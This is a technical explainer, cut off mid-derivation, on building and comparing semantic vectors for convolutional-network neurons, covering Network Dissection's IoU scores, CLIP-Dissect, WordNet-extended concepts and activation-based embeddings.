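# Semantic vectors for neurons in convolutional networks: how to build, compare, combine and check them

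## What a semantic vector is and why one label per neuron is not enough

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that recognises images. Each of its layers contains a few dozen to a few thousand small pattern detectors, called neurons. Training on a large set of example images, rather than an engineer, determines what each neuron detects, so researchers have to find it out afterwards. For a long time they recorded their findings as one label per neuron, such as "dog face", "striped texture" or "airplane". A semantic vector replaces the label with a list of numbers. Two neurons that respond to similar things should get similar lists, so anyone with the lists for a whole layer can calculate which neurons are alike, and by how much.

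### Neurons and activation maps

A filter is a small grid of weights that the network moves across an image one pixel at a time. At each position where the filter fits, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds up the products. Most networks also turn negative sums into zero. The resulting grid of numbers is called the activation map. For example, a two-by-two filter might have −1 on the left and 1 on the right in both rows. On a four-by-four grayscale image whose left half is black (0) and whose right half is white (1), the sum is 2 where the filter straddles the border and 0 where the four pixels under it are all alike. The activation map is therefore a three-by-three grid with 2s down the middle column and 0s on either side. The filter and its map together make up one neuron, which papers also call a unit, a channel or a filter.

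A second filter, with −1s in its top row and 1s in its bottom row, detects horizontal borders. The image has none, so this filter's map is all zeros. The map is still a three-by-three grid because both filters moved over the same image in the same steps, and the top middle cell corresponds to the same patch of the image in both maps. For any image, the neurons of one layer therefore produce maps of equal size, which researchers can compare cell by cell to see which neurons were active in the same place.

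Real layers are bigger but work the same way. A filter in the first layer has three sheets of weights, one each for red, green and blue, and filters in later layers take the previous layer's maps as input, as Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018) explain in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies VGG-16, a network whose last convolutional layer has 512 neurons. Each neuron has a map of 14 by 14 cells, so one photograph yields 512 maps of 196 numbers each.

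The word "neuron" can mean a filter or a single cell of a feature map. Qin and colleagues equate the neurons of a convolutional layer with its filters, but they also give AlexNet, an early and much-studied network, 650,000 neurons, which counts every cell of every map. AlexNet's five convolutional layers have 1,376 filters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" even more broadly, for any single number that a network computes from its input, including weighted mixtures of many neurons.

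In the toy example, the weights reveal the pattern. Deeper in a real network they don't, so researchers have to show the network a collection of images, called the probe dataset, and observe how its neurons respond. One often-used probe dataset is Broden, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled for *Network Dissection*. It has about 60,000 images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, many of them outlined pixel by pixel. *DUNE* (2026) points out that the probe dataset defines which concepts an analysis can find. For example, a neuron that responds to zebra stripes will seem inactive if none of the images contain stripes.

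### What a single label leaves out

Network Dissection, the best-known labelling method, compares the image areas where a neuron is most active with the areas outlined for each concept in the Broden dataset. It keeps the concept with the highest intersection over union (IoU, the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover), provided that the IoU exceeds 0.04. Bau and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a neuron will score badly if it detects something sensible that Broden has no label for.

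A neuron can respond to a consistent feature that the vocabulary has no single label for. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes neurons with logical combinations of labels instead of single ones. One neuron was labeled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three contain vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Another neuron had the label "bullring", with an IoU of only 0.05. It responded to sports fields in general, except football fields, and a longer formula that covered several kinds of field raised the IoU to 0.17.

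Han, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An Interpretable Neuron Embedding for Static Knowledge Distillation*, motivate their vectors by stating that one-third of neurons have no specific semantic meaning, and they credit this to the experiments with Network Dissection. The text of the 2017 Network Dissection paper contains no such statement. Its closest result comes from a test with human raters on an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the journal version, describes the procedure. People looked at the image patches that excited a neuron most and wrote a short phrase for it, and raters then judged whether the phrase was valid. Across the five layers, 882 of the 1,376 neurons passed and the other 36% did not.

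The figure of "a third" is about right, if this is where it comes from, but Han and colleagues use it for something it doesn't measure. The raters judged whether a neuron had a valid description written by a person. The automatic labels did worse. Even among the 882 neurons that people could describe, raters found that Network Dissection's label fit only 37% in the first layer, rising to 71% in the last. The share of neurons without a valid description also varies by layer, from 24% in the last to 51% in the second, and all these results come from a single network with an architecture from 2012, so I would not apply the figure to any other network. A neuron that no phrase describes may still have a function, and Han and colleagues themselves suspect that many of the hidden patterns have no name.

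Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows one in the network InceptionV1 that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, and maybe boats. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, describe an AlexNet neuron that is active on sheep, horses and cows but is not polysemantic, because it picks out a single concept, the torso of a farm animal. They also point out that a layer usually has far fewer neurons than there are concepts to encode, so we should expect some concepts to share a neuron.

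Estimates of how common polysemantic neurons are depend heavily on which activations are counted. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand, looking only at the top 0.5% of each neuron's activations, and judged 31% polysemantic. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) repeated the inspection with 128 neurons but included weaker activations, and reported about 85%. Both figures depend on people's judgement of which concepts belong together. The general finding has held up, though, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still reports that individual neurons often respond strongly to concepts that a human would consider unrelated.

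Network Dissection discards this information. Bau and colleagues knew that one neuron might detect several concepts but chose to keep only the top label, a choice that *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) criticizes. An obvious fix is to give each neuron more labels. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) does this, and drops any label too close in meaning to a better one.

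Adding more labels still doesn't give a distance between neurons, which is the third loss. In the VGG-16 layer with 512 neurons, Bau and colleagues found matches for 93 different concepts (51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours), and several neurons shared a label such as "airplane" or "head". Two "airplane" neurons could be duplicates, or one could respond to wings and the other to anything white against the sky, but their labels would be the same either way. As labels, "horse" and "cow" are also as different as "horse" and "sink". Measuring how close the words are in meaning would require turning each label into a vector, and then it makes more sense to build the vector from the neuron itself.

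### The neuron-by-concept table

The simplest way to keep what the single label loses is to keep all the scores. Put the neurons of a layer in rows and the concepts in columns, and write in each cell how well that neuron matches that concept. Here is an invented example with IoU scores:

| Neuron | dog | cat | car | wheel | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | dog |
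| B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | cat |
| C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.16 | wheel |
| D | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | wheel |
| E | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | none |

Each row of scores is a semantic vector. To compare two of them, most of the work in this area uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

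The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only their directions affect the result. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The scores here are never negative, so the result stays between 0 and 1.

Neurons A and B have different labels but a cosine of 0.96. Neurons C and D have the same label but a cosine of 0.64, because D is polysemantic and part of its vector represents dogs. A and C have a cosine of 0. Neuron E falls below the threshold and gets no label, but its cosine with A is almost exactly 1. E may be a weak version of A that labelling missed, or its scores may be so low that their proportions are mostly noise. The cosine can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths.

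Each column is a concept vector, which describes how the layer as a whole encodes one concept. The "dog" column (0.16, 0.12, 0.00, 0.12, 0.03), for example, has one number per neuron. With VGG-16's last convolutional layer and all of Broden, a row would have 1,197 entries and a column 512. Comparing rows shows which neurons are alike, while comparing columns shows which concepts the layer encodes similarly. The "dog" and "cat" columns above have a cosine of 0.83, but a neuron that responds to dogs doesn't necessarily respond to cats, since neuron D responds only to dogs of the two.

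Semantic vectors and concept vectors are easy to confuse because of the names papers give them. Fong and Vedaldi learn one weight per filter for each concept, which gives concept vectors. They call these "concept embeddings" in the body of the paper but "filter embeddings" in the abstract, which sounds like one vector per filter. The title of *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) mentions both neurons and concepts, but its vectors are directions in a layer of 2,048 channels, so they are concept vectors too. In their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) make a similar distinction between explanations at the level of a neuron and explanations at the level of a layer. Whatever a paper calls its vectors, they are semantic vectors if there is one for each neuron.

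### The idea borrowed from word2vec

A semantic vector doesn't need named columns. Several methods are inspired by word2vec, a 2013 technique for turning words into vectors. It gives every word a random list of numbers, then goes through a large body of text and adjusts the lists so that each word's vector gets better at predicting the words around it. "Tea" and "coffee" both appear near "cup", "drink" and "hot", so their vectors end up close together without anyone defining either word. The individual numbers have no names, and a vector's meaning comes entirely from which other vectors are near it.

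For neurons, images take the place of text. Han and colleagues invoke word2vec when they assume that neurons with similar activation maps for the same image have similar meanings, but the analogy is loose. Word2vec gives "tea" and "coffee" similar vectors because they can fill the same position in a sentence, whether or not they appear together. Neurons with similar maps are active together in the same place, so they are more like "bread" and "butter", which often appear together. A neuron for wheels and a neuron for the lower edge of a car might have similar maps without detecting the same thing.

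### Where the numbers come from

Researchers have three kinds of raw material for a semantic vector, and the choice depends on what the vector is for.

Annotated images give the table above, with one named number per concept. This suits anyone who has to explain a result, because the reader can compare two rows and see that the neurons are alike because both respond to, say, fur and grass. Other kinds of vector can also be checked against the table. The drawback is that the images have to be annotated. The table would also still have no column for vertical rails, though the vertical-rails neuron's row would at least show some response to cradles, buses and fire escapes.

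Building vectors from the neurons' own activations requires no annotation. Recording the activation maps of all neurons in a layer on the same images gives neurons with similar maps similar vectors, including neurons that nobody has a word for. This helps find related neurons within one layer, and Han and colleagues also use the resulting similarities to train a smaller network. However, the vectors have no names attached, so they may place neuron 40 next to neuron 212 without indicating what the two have in common.

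*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) builds a vector for each neuron from the images that activate it most. It embeds these images with a vision-language model such as CLIP and averages the embeddings. CLIP places images and text in the same vector space, so a user can type a phrase and search for the nearest neurons. The vectors can also be used to describe what a network has learned, compare networks with different architectures, and audit a network for concepts it should not rely on. Each vector covers only the neuron's strongest responses, as represented by the vision-language model.

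## Building the vector from annotated images

The neuron-by-concept table has one score for every pair of neuron and concept. Network Dissection calculates all of these scores before it picks a single label for each neuron, so following its procedure without the labeling step gives the vectors.

### How Network Dissection scores a neuron

The procedure uses labels from Broden, a dataset that Bau and colleagues made by merging several older ones. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, while most other labels apply to individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black".

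For each neuron, the steps are:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the neuron's activation map.
2. Pool the values from all positions in all images, and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed. Each neuron gets its own threshold, so neurons with weak and strong outputs end up with about the same amount of active area. On a 14-by-14 map, 0.5% is about one cell per image on average.
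3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotated image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels with weighted averages of the nearest original cells.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. The marked pixels form the neuron's mask for that image.
5. Compare the masks with the labelled area of every concept and calculate the IoU.

With $M_k(x)$ for the mask of neuron $k$ on image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ for the area labelled with concept $c$, the score is

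$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where the vertical bars count pixels. The sums run only over images with at least one label from the same category as $c$. Otherwise a dog in an image that nobody labelled for objects would count as background.

Suppose a neuron's masks add up to 10 million pixels, the dogs in the same images cover 46 million, and the two overlap on 6 million. The union is 10 + 46 − 6 = 50 million pixels, so the IoU is only 0.12, even though 60% of the neuron's active area is on dogs.

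### Keeping the whole row

Han and colleagues join a neuron's IoU scores for all 1,197 Broden concepts into one vector, whereas Network Dissection would keep only the highest score. They use these vectors as a reference to check the ones they learn without annotations. They don't need the 0.04 cut-off, because no neuron has to qualify for a label.

The example from here on uses the following invented scores. The letters stand for different neurons from those in the earlier table.

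| Neuron | dog | cat | wheel | grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

With single labels, A and B would both be "dog" and C and D would both be "wheel". The rows show that B matches the same concepts as A in the same proportions, but only half as well, and that D's label depends on a difference of 0.01 between its scores for wheels and dogs. The grass scores are all small but above zero, which could happen even if none of these neurons detects grass. Dogs and cars often stand on or near grass, so a mask that extends past the edge of a dog will often cover some.

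The columns are the same for every network, so rows from two networks can be compared directly as long as the builder used the same probe images and settings for both.

### What distorts the scores

Zhou and colleagues varied the 0.5% threshold between 0.25% and 4% and found that looser thresholds gave more neurons general labels such as colours and textures. One of their neurons responds most strongly to paintings and another to horses, but with a loose threshold both scored highest on "brown", so rows built that way would make the two neurons look alike. Part of the reason is that IoU favours concepts whose total area is close to the neuron's active area. Colours cover a lot of pixels, so their scores rise when the active area grows. Thresholds stricter than 0.5% missed some objects. No setting is correct for every purpose, so it makes sense to build the rows at two or three thresholds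 and check whether the same neurons still come out as similar.

Small objects get low scores partly because activation maps are coarse. If the image is 224 pixels wide and the map has 14 cells per side, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the enlarged maps may be out of place by a few pixels. A mask of 112 by 112 pixels with exactly the right shape still has an IoU of 0.87 if it sits 4 pixels too far right and 4 too low, but the same shift reduces the IoU to 0.39 for an object of 16 by 16 pixels. The formula also adds up pixels over the whole dataset before dividing, so one dog that fills the frame outweighs many dogs in the distance. A low score for "cup" may therefore be due more to the size of cups in the images than to how the neuron responds to them.

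Scenes are at the other extreme, because a scene label covers the entire image while the neuron's mask covers only a small part of it. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* describes ImRoU, a variant of IoU that penalises overlap a randomly activated mask would also have. Researchers have used it to reduce the number of scene concepts in explanations.

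Gaps in the vocabulary, such as the missing label for vertical rails, cause a different kind of error. Zhou and colleagues give two more examples, the corner of a room and the leg of a wooden stool. A neuron for such legs would get a low IoU with "chair", because most of a chair is not a leg. Sometimes a neuron gets a wrong label instead, as when an AlexNet neuron that people described as "horizontal lines" got the label "crosswalk". A full row makes up for a missing label only if the neuron also overlaps with labeled concepts, such as walls and ceilings for the corner of a room.

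### Counting classes instead of outlining objects

Outlining objects by hand takes a lot of time, but Sadeghi (2018), in *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, built vectors from existing labels. ImageNet, a dataset used to train many image classifiers, has 1.3 million photographs, each assigned to one of 1,000 classes. For each neuron in the convolutional layers of VGG-16, Sadeghi took the 100 images that activated it most and counted how many belonged to each class. A neuron's vector might contain 40 for one breed of dog, 35 for another, 25 for a third and 0 for the remaining 997 classes.

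Building these rows doesn't require outlines, enlarged maps or IoU. Sadeghi used them to compare neurons and to measure how many classes each neuron responds to. The measure is the flatness of a row divided by its sparsity. Flatness is high when the counts are spread evenly, and sparsity is high when a few classes account for nearly all of them. Neurons in the early layers had high values, while in the later layers more neurons responded to few classes.

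A neuron with a single, simple meaning can have a high value, so the high values are not evidence of polysemantic neurons. A neuron that detects only red patches will be active on fire engines, strawberries and ladybirds, and its row will look flat. A general dog neuron will also have its 100 images spread over many breeds, since ImageNet treats each breed as a separate class.

Class labels also name only the main subject of a photograph, so the rows have no columns for fur, stripes or grass. A neuron that detects grass would get high counts for whichever animals people tend to photograph on lawns. The counts come from fewer than one in 10,000 images, and the 100th image counts as much as the first. Still, the method is a reasonable first attempt for someone who has only class labels, especially for the later layers of a classifier.

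### Replacing the annotators with a vision-language model

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no labelled images. It takes any collection of images and any list of words, then calculates the inner product of the CLIP vectors for each image-word pair, which indicates how well the word fits the image. These values form a table with one row per image and one column per word, which replaces the human annotations.

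The neuron contributes a list of its own. For every image, CLIP-Dissect averages the neuron's activation map into a single number, so a collection of 10,000 images gives a list of 10,000 activations. The remaining step is to compare this list with each word's column. Oikarinen and Weng found that cosine similarity does poorly here, and suggest that it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the neuron. They got the best results with a score called SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information):

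$$s(k,t) = \log \prod_x \bigl[\,1 + w_k(x)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\,\bigr] - \lambda \log p(t)$$

Here $w_k(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ belongs among the neuron's most activating images, and $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability of word $t$ given the image, calculated from CLIP's output. If $w_k(x)$ is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the image has no effect. If $w_k(x)$ is 1, the bracket equals $p(t \mid x)$, so the word has to fit the image for the score to stay high. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes words that fit almost any image.

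To test the labels, Oikarinen and Weng used the final layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for a known class. They took the 267 output neurons of a scene-recognition ResNet-18 whose class names appear in Broden, and gave CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection the same Broden images and vocabulary. CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% of these neurons and Network Dissection for 44%. The comparison is fair, but output neurons are probably easier to name than hidden ones. For 500 randomly chosen neurons, the descriptions were a good match 65.5% of the time on average.

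Oikarinen and Weng keep only the best word for each neuron, but here too the full row of scores is available. Li, Jeong and colleagues (2024) use this row as the neuron's vector in *CAN*. They trained one ResNet-50 on 550 classes of artificial objects and another on 450 classes of natural ones, scored the neurons of both against the same words, and plotted them on one map. Both networks had neurons that scored well on "sled dog". In the network trained on artificial objects, these neurons responded to working dogs and their sleds, while those in the other network responded to huskies and malamutes, mostly in residential areas. The researchers noticed this difference by looking at the images. Two neurons with similar scores for the same word may therefore detect different things.

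CLIP-Dissect averages each neuron's activation map, which removes all information about where the neuron was active. If every cow in the collection stands on grass, a cow neuron and a grass neuron may get nearly the same row. IoU would separate them, because the cow and the grass occupy different pixels. CLIP's errors also carry over into the vectors, and they will be the same for every neuron.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

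Later methods address particular weaknesses of CLIP-Dissect. One is that its general-purpose CLIP model may not cover the terms of a specialised field. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) replaces this model with Mammo-CLIP, a vision-language model for mammograms, and otherwise follows the original method closely. It also collects the SoftWPMI scores of all neurons and concepts in one matrix, whose rows can serve directly as semantic vectors.

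A segmentation model, which outlines objects automatically, can recover the lost locations. Oikarinen and Weng mention that a 2020 version of Network Dissection already did this, but it could only find concepts that the segmentation model had learned from labelled images. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses segmentation models that accept arbitrary words, so IoU rows can be calculated for concepts that no annotator has outlined, although any errors in the outlines will affect the scores.

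*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) distinguishes cows from the grass around them without using outlines. For each image that strongly activates a neuron, the method looks for similar images that activate it only weakly. A vision-language model then describes what the strongly activating images have that the others lack. If the neuron detects cows, the weakly activating images should show empty meadows, which rules out "grass" as an explanation.

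A fixed word list, even one with 20,000 entries, limits which concepts can be found. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose a concept and an image generator produce pictures of it. They measure how strongly the neuron responds to the pictures, then repeat the cycle with the results so far. On average, 25% of the concepts they found were ones that predefined vocabularies had missed. They also report AUC gains over earlier methods of up to 0.15 for networks trained on ImageNet and up to 0.05 for those trained on the scene dataset Places365. AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it.

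However, LINE produces a separate list of concepts for each neuron, and lists with different entries can't be compared as vectors. To get a table, one would have to pool the concepts and score every neuron on all of them. Linear Explanations, which *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes, comes closer to producing a vector. It explains a neuron with a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", which is equivalent to a table row with zeros in all other columns.

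The older method, Network Dissection, is still useful. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applied both Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect to the same ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect's labels were more varied and sometimes captured something that Network Dissection had missed, but they also included words like "fostering" and "bibliographic". Network Dissection's labels were more concrete, so vectors with columns named after them are better for explaining to someone why two neurons are alike.

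### When related concepts count as unrelated

The columns of the table are treated as independent. Suppose one neuron detects cats, with an IoU of 0.10 for "cat" and 0 for "tiger", and another detects tigers, with the scores reversed. The cosine similarity of their vectors is 0, the same as for a cat neuron and a wheel neuron. The opposite error occurs when the vocabulary contains both "cat" and "feline", because a single response fills two columns and cats count twice in every comparison.

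Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, add broader concepts using WordNet, a database that records which concepts are kinds of which others. Broden has no outlines for "feline", for example, but WordNet records that a cat is a feline, so every outlined cat is also an outlined feline. They build the mask of a broader concept by merging the masks of all the narrower concepts under it, then calculate its IoU as usual. This turned Broden's 672 object labels into 1,177 concepts without new annotation. More than half of the concepts that matched at least one AlexNet neuron came from the merged masks, even with a low cut-off.

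If the cat neuron and the tiger neuron both score 0.06 on the new "feline" column, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.26. The wheel neuron scores 0 in that column, so its cosine with both stays at 0. Li and colleagues instead add the broader words from the same database to their list and use CLIP to score "feline" directly. This requires no masks, but the scores depend on how well CLIP matches the word to the images it covers.

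With the hierarchy included, a dog neuron scores on "dog", "canine", "carnivore" and "animal", while a neuron for a concept with fewer levels above it scores on fewer columns. WordNet's level of detail therefore affects which neurons come out as similar, and giving the broader columns less weight would reduce this effect. WordNet also groups things by what they are, which is often different from how they look. It puts zebras near horses, but a neuron for stripes has more in common with one for striped shirts.

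A hierarchy is also useful for summaries. Dreyer and colleagues group labelled neurons under parent categories and count 146 neurons for dogs, 34 for insects and 31 for birds in the last layer of one network.

Massidda and Bacciu also propose an alternative to IoU: recall, the share of a concept's pixels that the neuron's mask covers. They argue that IoU hides the secondary meanings of polysemantic neurons, because a mask split between dogs and wheels gets a mediocre score for both. For one ResNet-18 neuron, IoU ranked "house" first with 0.098 and "shelter" second with 0.035, while recall gave 0.63 for "bandstand", 0.57 for "pavilion" and 0.47 for "shed". The recall list is more specific, but recall ignores everything else that activates the neuron, so a high score doesn't mean that the neuron is selective. A rare concept can also reach a high recall from just a few images. I would keep the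 IoU scores and add recall in a second table.

### Are the scores too low to mean anything?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, thinks Network Dissection's numbers don't support its conclusions. Bau and colleagues don't explain why they chose an IoU cut-off of 0.04, and even the best neurons they show reach only about 0.30. In ResNet, the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of neurons pass the cut-off, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any neuron.

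Freiesleben takes an IoU of 0.30 to mean that the neuron and the concept match "only to 30%". This is too harsh, because the 0.5% threshold limits how high the score can be. In the example with 10 million active pixels and 46 million dog pixels, the IoU would be just 0.22 even if every active pixel lay on a dog. If a neuron's active pixels were scattered at random, its expected IoU would be at most about 0.005 for any concept, so 0.04 is at least eight times the chance level. This is a reason to take scores above 0.04 seriously, though it doesn't justify choosing 0.04 as the cutoff over 0.03 or 0.06. It is less reassuring for rare concepts, because some Broden labels have as few as 10 images, and one chance overlap can then raise the score considerably.

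Bau and colleagues answer that their results don't depend on the cut-off, because a different value changes how many neurons count as detectors in every network but not the order of the networks. This is a good answer for their purpose, which was to compare whole networks by the number of distinct concepts they detect.

It doesn't cover comparisons of single neurons. In the table above, all four neurons pass a cut-off of 0.04, and the layer detects two distinct concepts, dogs and wheels. At 0.10, B and D lose their labels, but A and C keep theirs, so the layer still detects two concepts. A comparison of networks would give the same result at either cut-off, but B would count as a dog neuron only at the lower one. The labels of real neurons can also change with the activation threshold, as when Zhou and colleagues' horse and painting neurons both became "brown".

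A vector that keeps every score avoids the cut-off, but it also keeps meaningless scores. The maximum score also differs between concepts, so an IoU of 0.04 may be close to the maximum for "sky" but poor for "dog". *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) replaces IoU with AUC, partly because small positive IoU scores could be random. AUC has the same range for every concept, with 0.5 as the chance level, and it has a significance test. It needs no activation threshold and works with labels for whole images. Testing every score in a vector requires a correction for the number of concepts, since at the usual 5% level about 60 of 1,197 unrelated concepts would pass by chance.

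Where a cut-off is unavoidable, it can at least be based on human judgement. Li and colleagues count a neuron as detecting a concept if its SoftWPMI exceeds 0.16, a value that Oikarinen and Weng derived from a user study. For neurons above this value, on average, more than 75% of the ten most activating images fit the top concept. The threshold applies only to SoftWPMI, and Li and colleagues recommend recalibrating it for other models.

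## Building the vector from activations

A table of annotated concepts has no columns for unlabelled concepts. But every neuron produces an activation map for every image, and these activations can be used as the vector instead.

### A neuron as its list of responses

A neuron is a function that turns an image into numbers. A lookup table with its output for every possible image would describe it completely, as Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, point out, but the table would be infinite. They therefore keep only the neuron's responses to a finite set of images of the kind that matters, such as natural photographs. For a neuron with one output per image, the vector for neuron $i$ over the images $x_1$ to $x_m$ is

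$$\mathbf{z}_i = \bigl(z_i(x_1),\, z_i(x_2),\, \dots,\, z_i(x_m)\bigr)$$

Each entry corresponds to one image in the probe dataset, so two neurons have similar vectors if they are active on the same images. Vectors of neurons from different networks are also comparable if they use the same images in the same order.

Raghu and colleagues used these vectors to compare whole layers. In one experiment, they trained a network on small photographs and examined a layer of 512 neurons. A set of 25 well-chosen mixtures of neurons gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer, while 100 single neurons couldn't match the accuracy of 20 mixtures. Much of what the layer encodes is therefore spread over several neurons. The vector of one neuron captures only part of it, so comparisons between single neurons can miss the rest.

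Researchers still use plain response vectors. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) records the activations of four networks on the same 50,000 ImageNet images and finds, for every neuron in one network, the largest absolute correlation with any neuron in another. Because of the absolute value, two neurons count as a match even if one is active whenever the other is inactive. That makes sense for measuring how much two networks overlap, but a semantic vector should keep the sign, because "dog" and "anything except a dog" are not similar meanings.

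### Every position or one number per image

A convolutional neuron produces a whole map for each image, so building its vector requires choosing how to handle the positions in the map. To compare two versions of the same layer, Raghu and colleagues keep every position and join the maps of all images into one long vector. For a neuron in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, 196 positions × 60,000 probe images gives about 12 million numbers. The vectors for all 512 neurons in the layer take up about 24 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

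*An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* (Lu and Perer, 2022) keeps only the highest value in each map. With the same layer and dataset, this would reduce each neuron's vector to 60,000 numbers and the vectors for the whole layer to about 0.12 gigabytes.

An invented example shows what each choice loses. The maps here have only two cells, left and right:

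| Neuron | Dog facing left | Dog facing right | Close-up of a face | One maximum per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face 1 | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Face 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Tail | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4, 0 |

The two face neurons have a cosine of 1 whether the vectors keep every position or only one maximum per image. Face 1 and the tail neuron have a cosine of 0 when every position is kept, because a dog's face and tail are never in the same cell. With one maximum per image, their cosine rises to 0.82. Only the close-up, which shows no tail, then separates them, so the result depends on how often photographers crop out the tail.

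Keeping the positions can also make related neurons look dissimilar. If one neuron peaks on a dog's eyes and another on its nose, one cell lower, their vectors may have a cosine near 0 even though both are active on the same faces. Positions also make it harder to compare neurons from different layers, because the cells of the two grids don't correspond to each other. For such comparisons, Raghu and colleagues treat every cell as a separate neuron, so a channel no longer has a single vector. Lists of maxima don't include positions, so they can be compared across layers while keeping one vector per channel.

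Lu and Perer's tool uses both kinds of information. They trained a VGG-16 to recognise suspicious patches of mammograms and plotted its last-layer neurons as dots, using principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each neuron's list of maxima to two numbers. When a radiologist outlines a region on a patch, the tool enlarges the dots of neurons whose active area overlaps the region with an IoU above 0.2. It thus supplies the positions missing from the vectors when the user asks about a particular image. Lu and Perer say their vectors take less computation than learned ones because they need no optimisation, but acknowledge that the system lacks extensive evaluation.

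Another option is to average each map, as Zaigrajew and colleagues do before they label neurons. The average doesn't separate the strength of a response from its area. A small watermark that causes an activation of 9.8 in one cell of a 196-cell map has an average of 0.05, and so does a faint response of 0.05 in every cell. The maximum would distinguish the two, but it would give the same value for one dog and a pack of ten. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) bases the choice between average and maximum on the purpose of the analysis. It also standardises each neuron's responses to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that neurons don't look different just because some have larger outputs. Lists of raw maxima need a step like this before PCA, which is sensitive to the size of the numbers.

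Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, keep the positions but average the maps of all images in a class. They then subtract the average over all classes to show how the class differs from the rest. A neuron's vector has one map per class, so with 14-by-14 maps and 1,000 classes it has 196,000 numbers, however many images are used. They chose their layout method using handwritten digits, where a given stroke is in roughly the same place each time. In ordinary photographs, averaging blurs the positions. Averaging the three dog images in the table, without the subtraction, gives Face 1 and the tail neuron a cosine of 0.95, higher than the cosine from the maxima.

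### Learning a short vector from the maps

Han and colleagues replace the long list of responses with only 16 numbers per neuron. They used a ResNet-18 that had already been trained on ImageNet, took the neurons at the end of each block of layers, and showed the network the Broden images without their annotations. The procedure is:

1. Give every neuron in a layer a random vector of 16 numbers.
2. Run an image through the network and unroll each neuron's activation map into a single row of numbers.
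3. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of maps, and separately of every pair of semantic vectors.
4. Convert each neuron's cosines into weights that add up to 1, using a softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each cosine and divides by the total.
5. Adjust the semantic vectors so that their weights come closer to the weights from the maps, and continue with the next images.

With $\mathbf{a}_i$ for the unrolled map of neuron $i$ and $\mathbf{s}_i$ for its semantic vector, the two sets of weights are

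$$p(j\mid i)=\frac{e^{\cos(\mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{a}_j)}}{\sum_m e^{\cos(\mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{a}_m)}},\qquad q(j\mid i)=\frac{e^{\cos(\mathbf{s}_i,\mathbf{s}_j)}}{\sum_m e^{\cos(\mathbf{s}_i,\mathbf{s}_m)}}$$

The weights $p$ are the targets. The loss is the cross-entropy between targets and weights, averaged over the $C$ neurons of a layer and over the $L$ layers:

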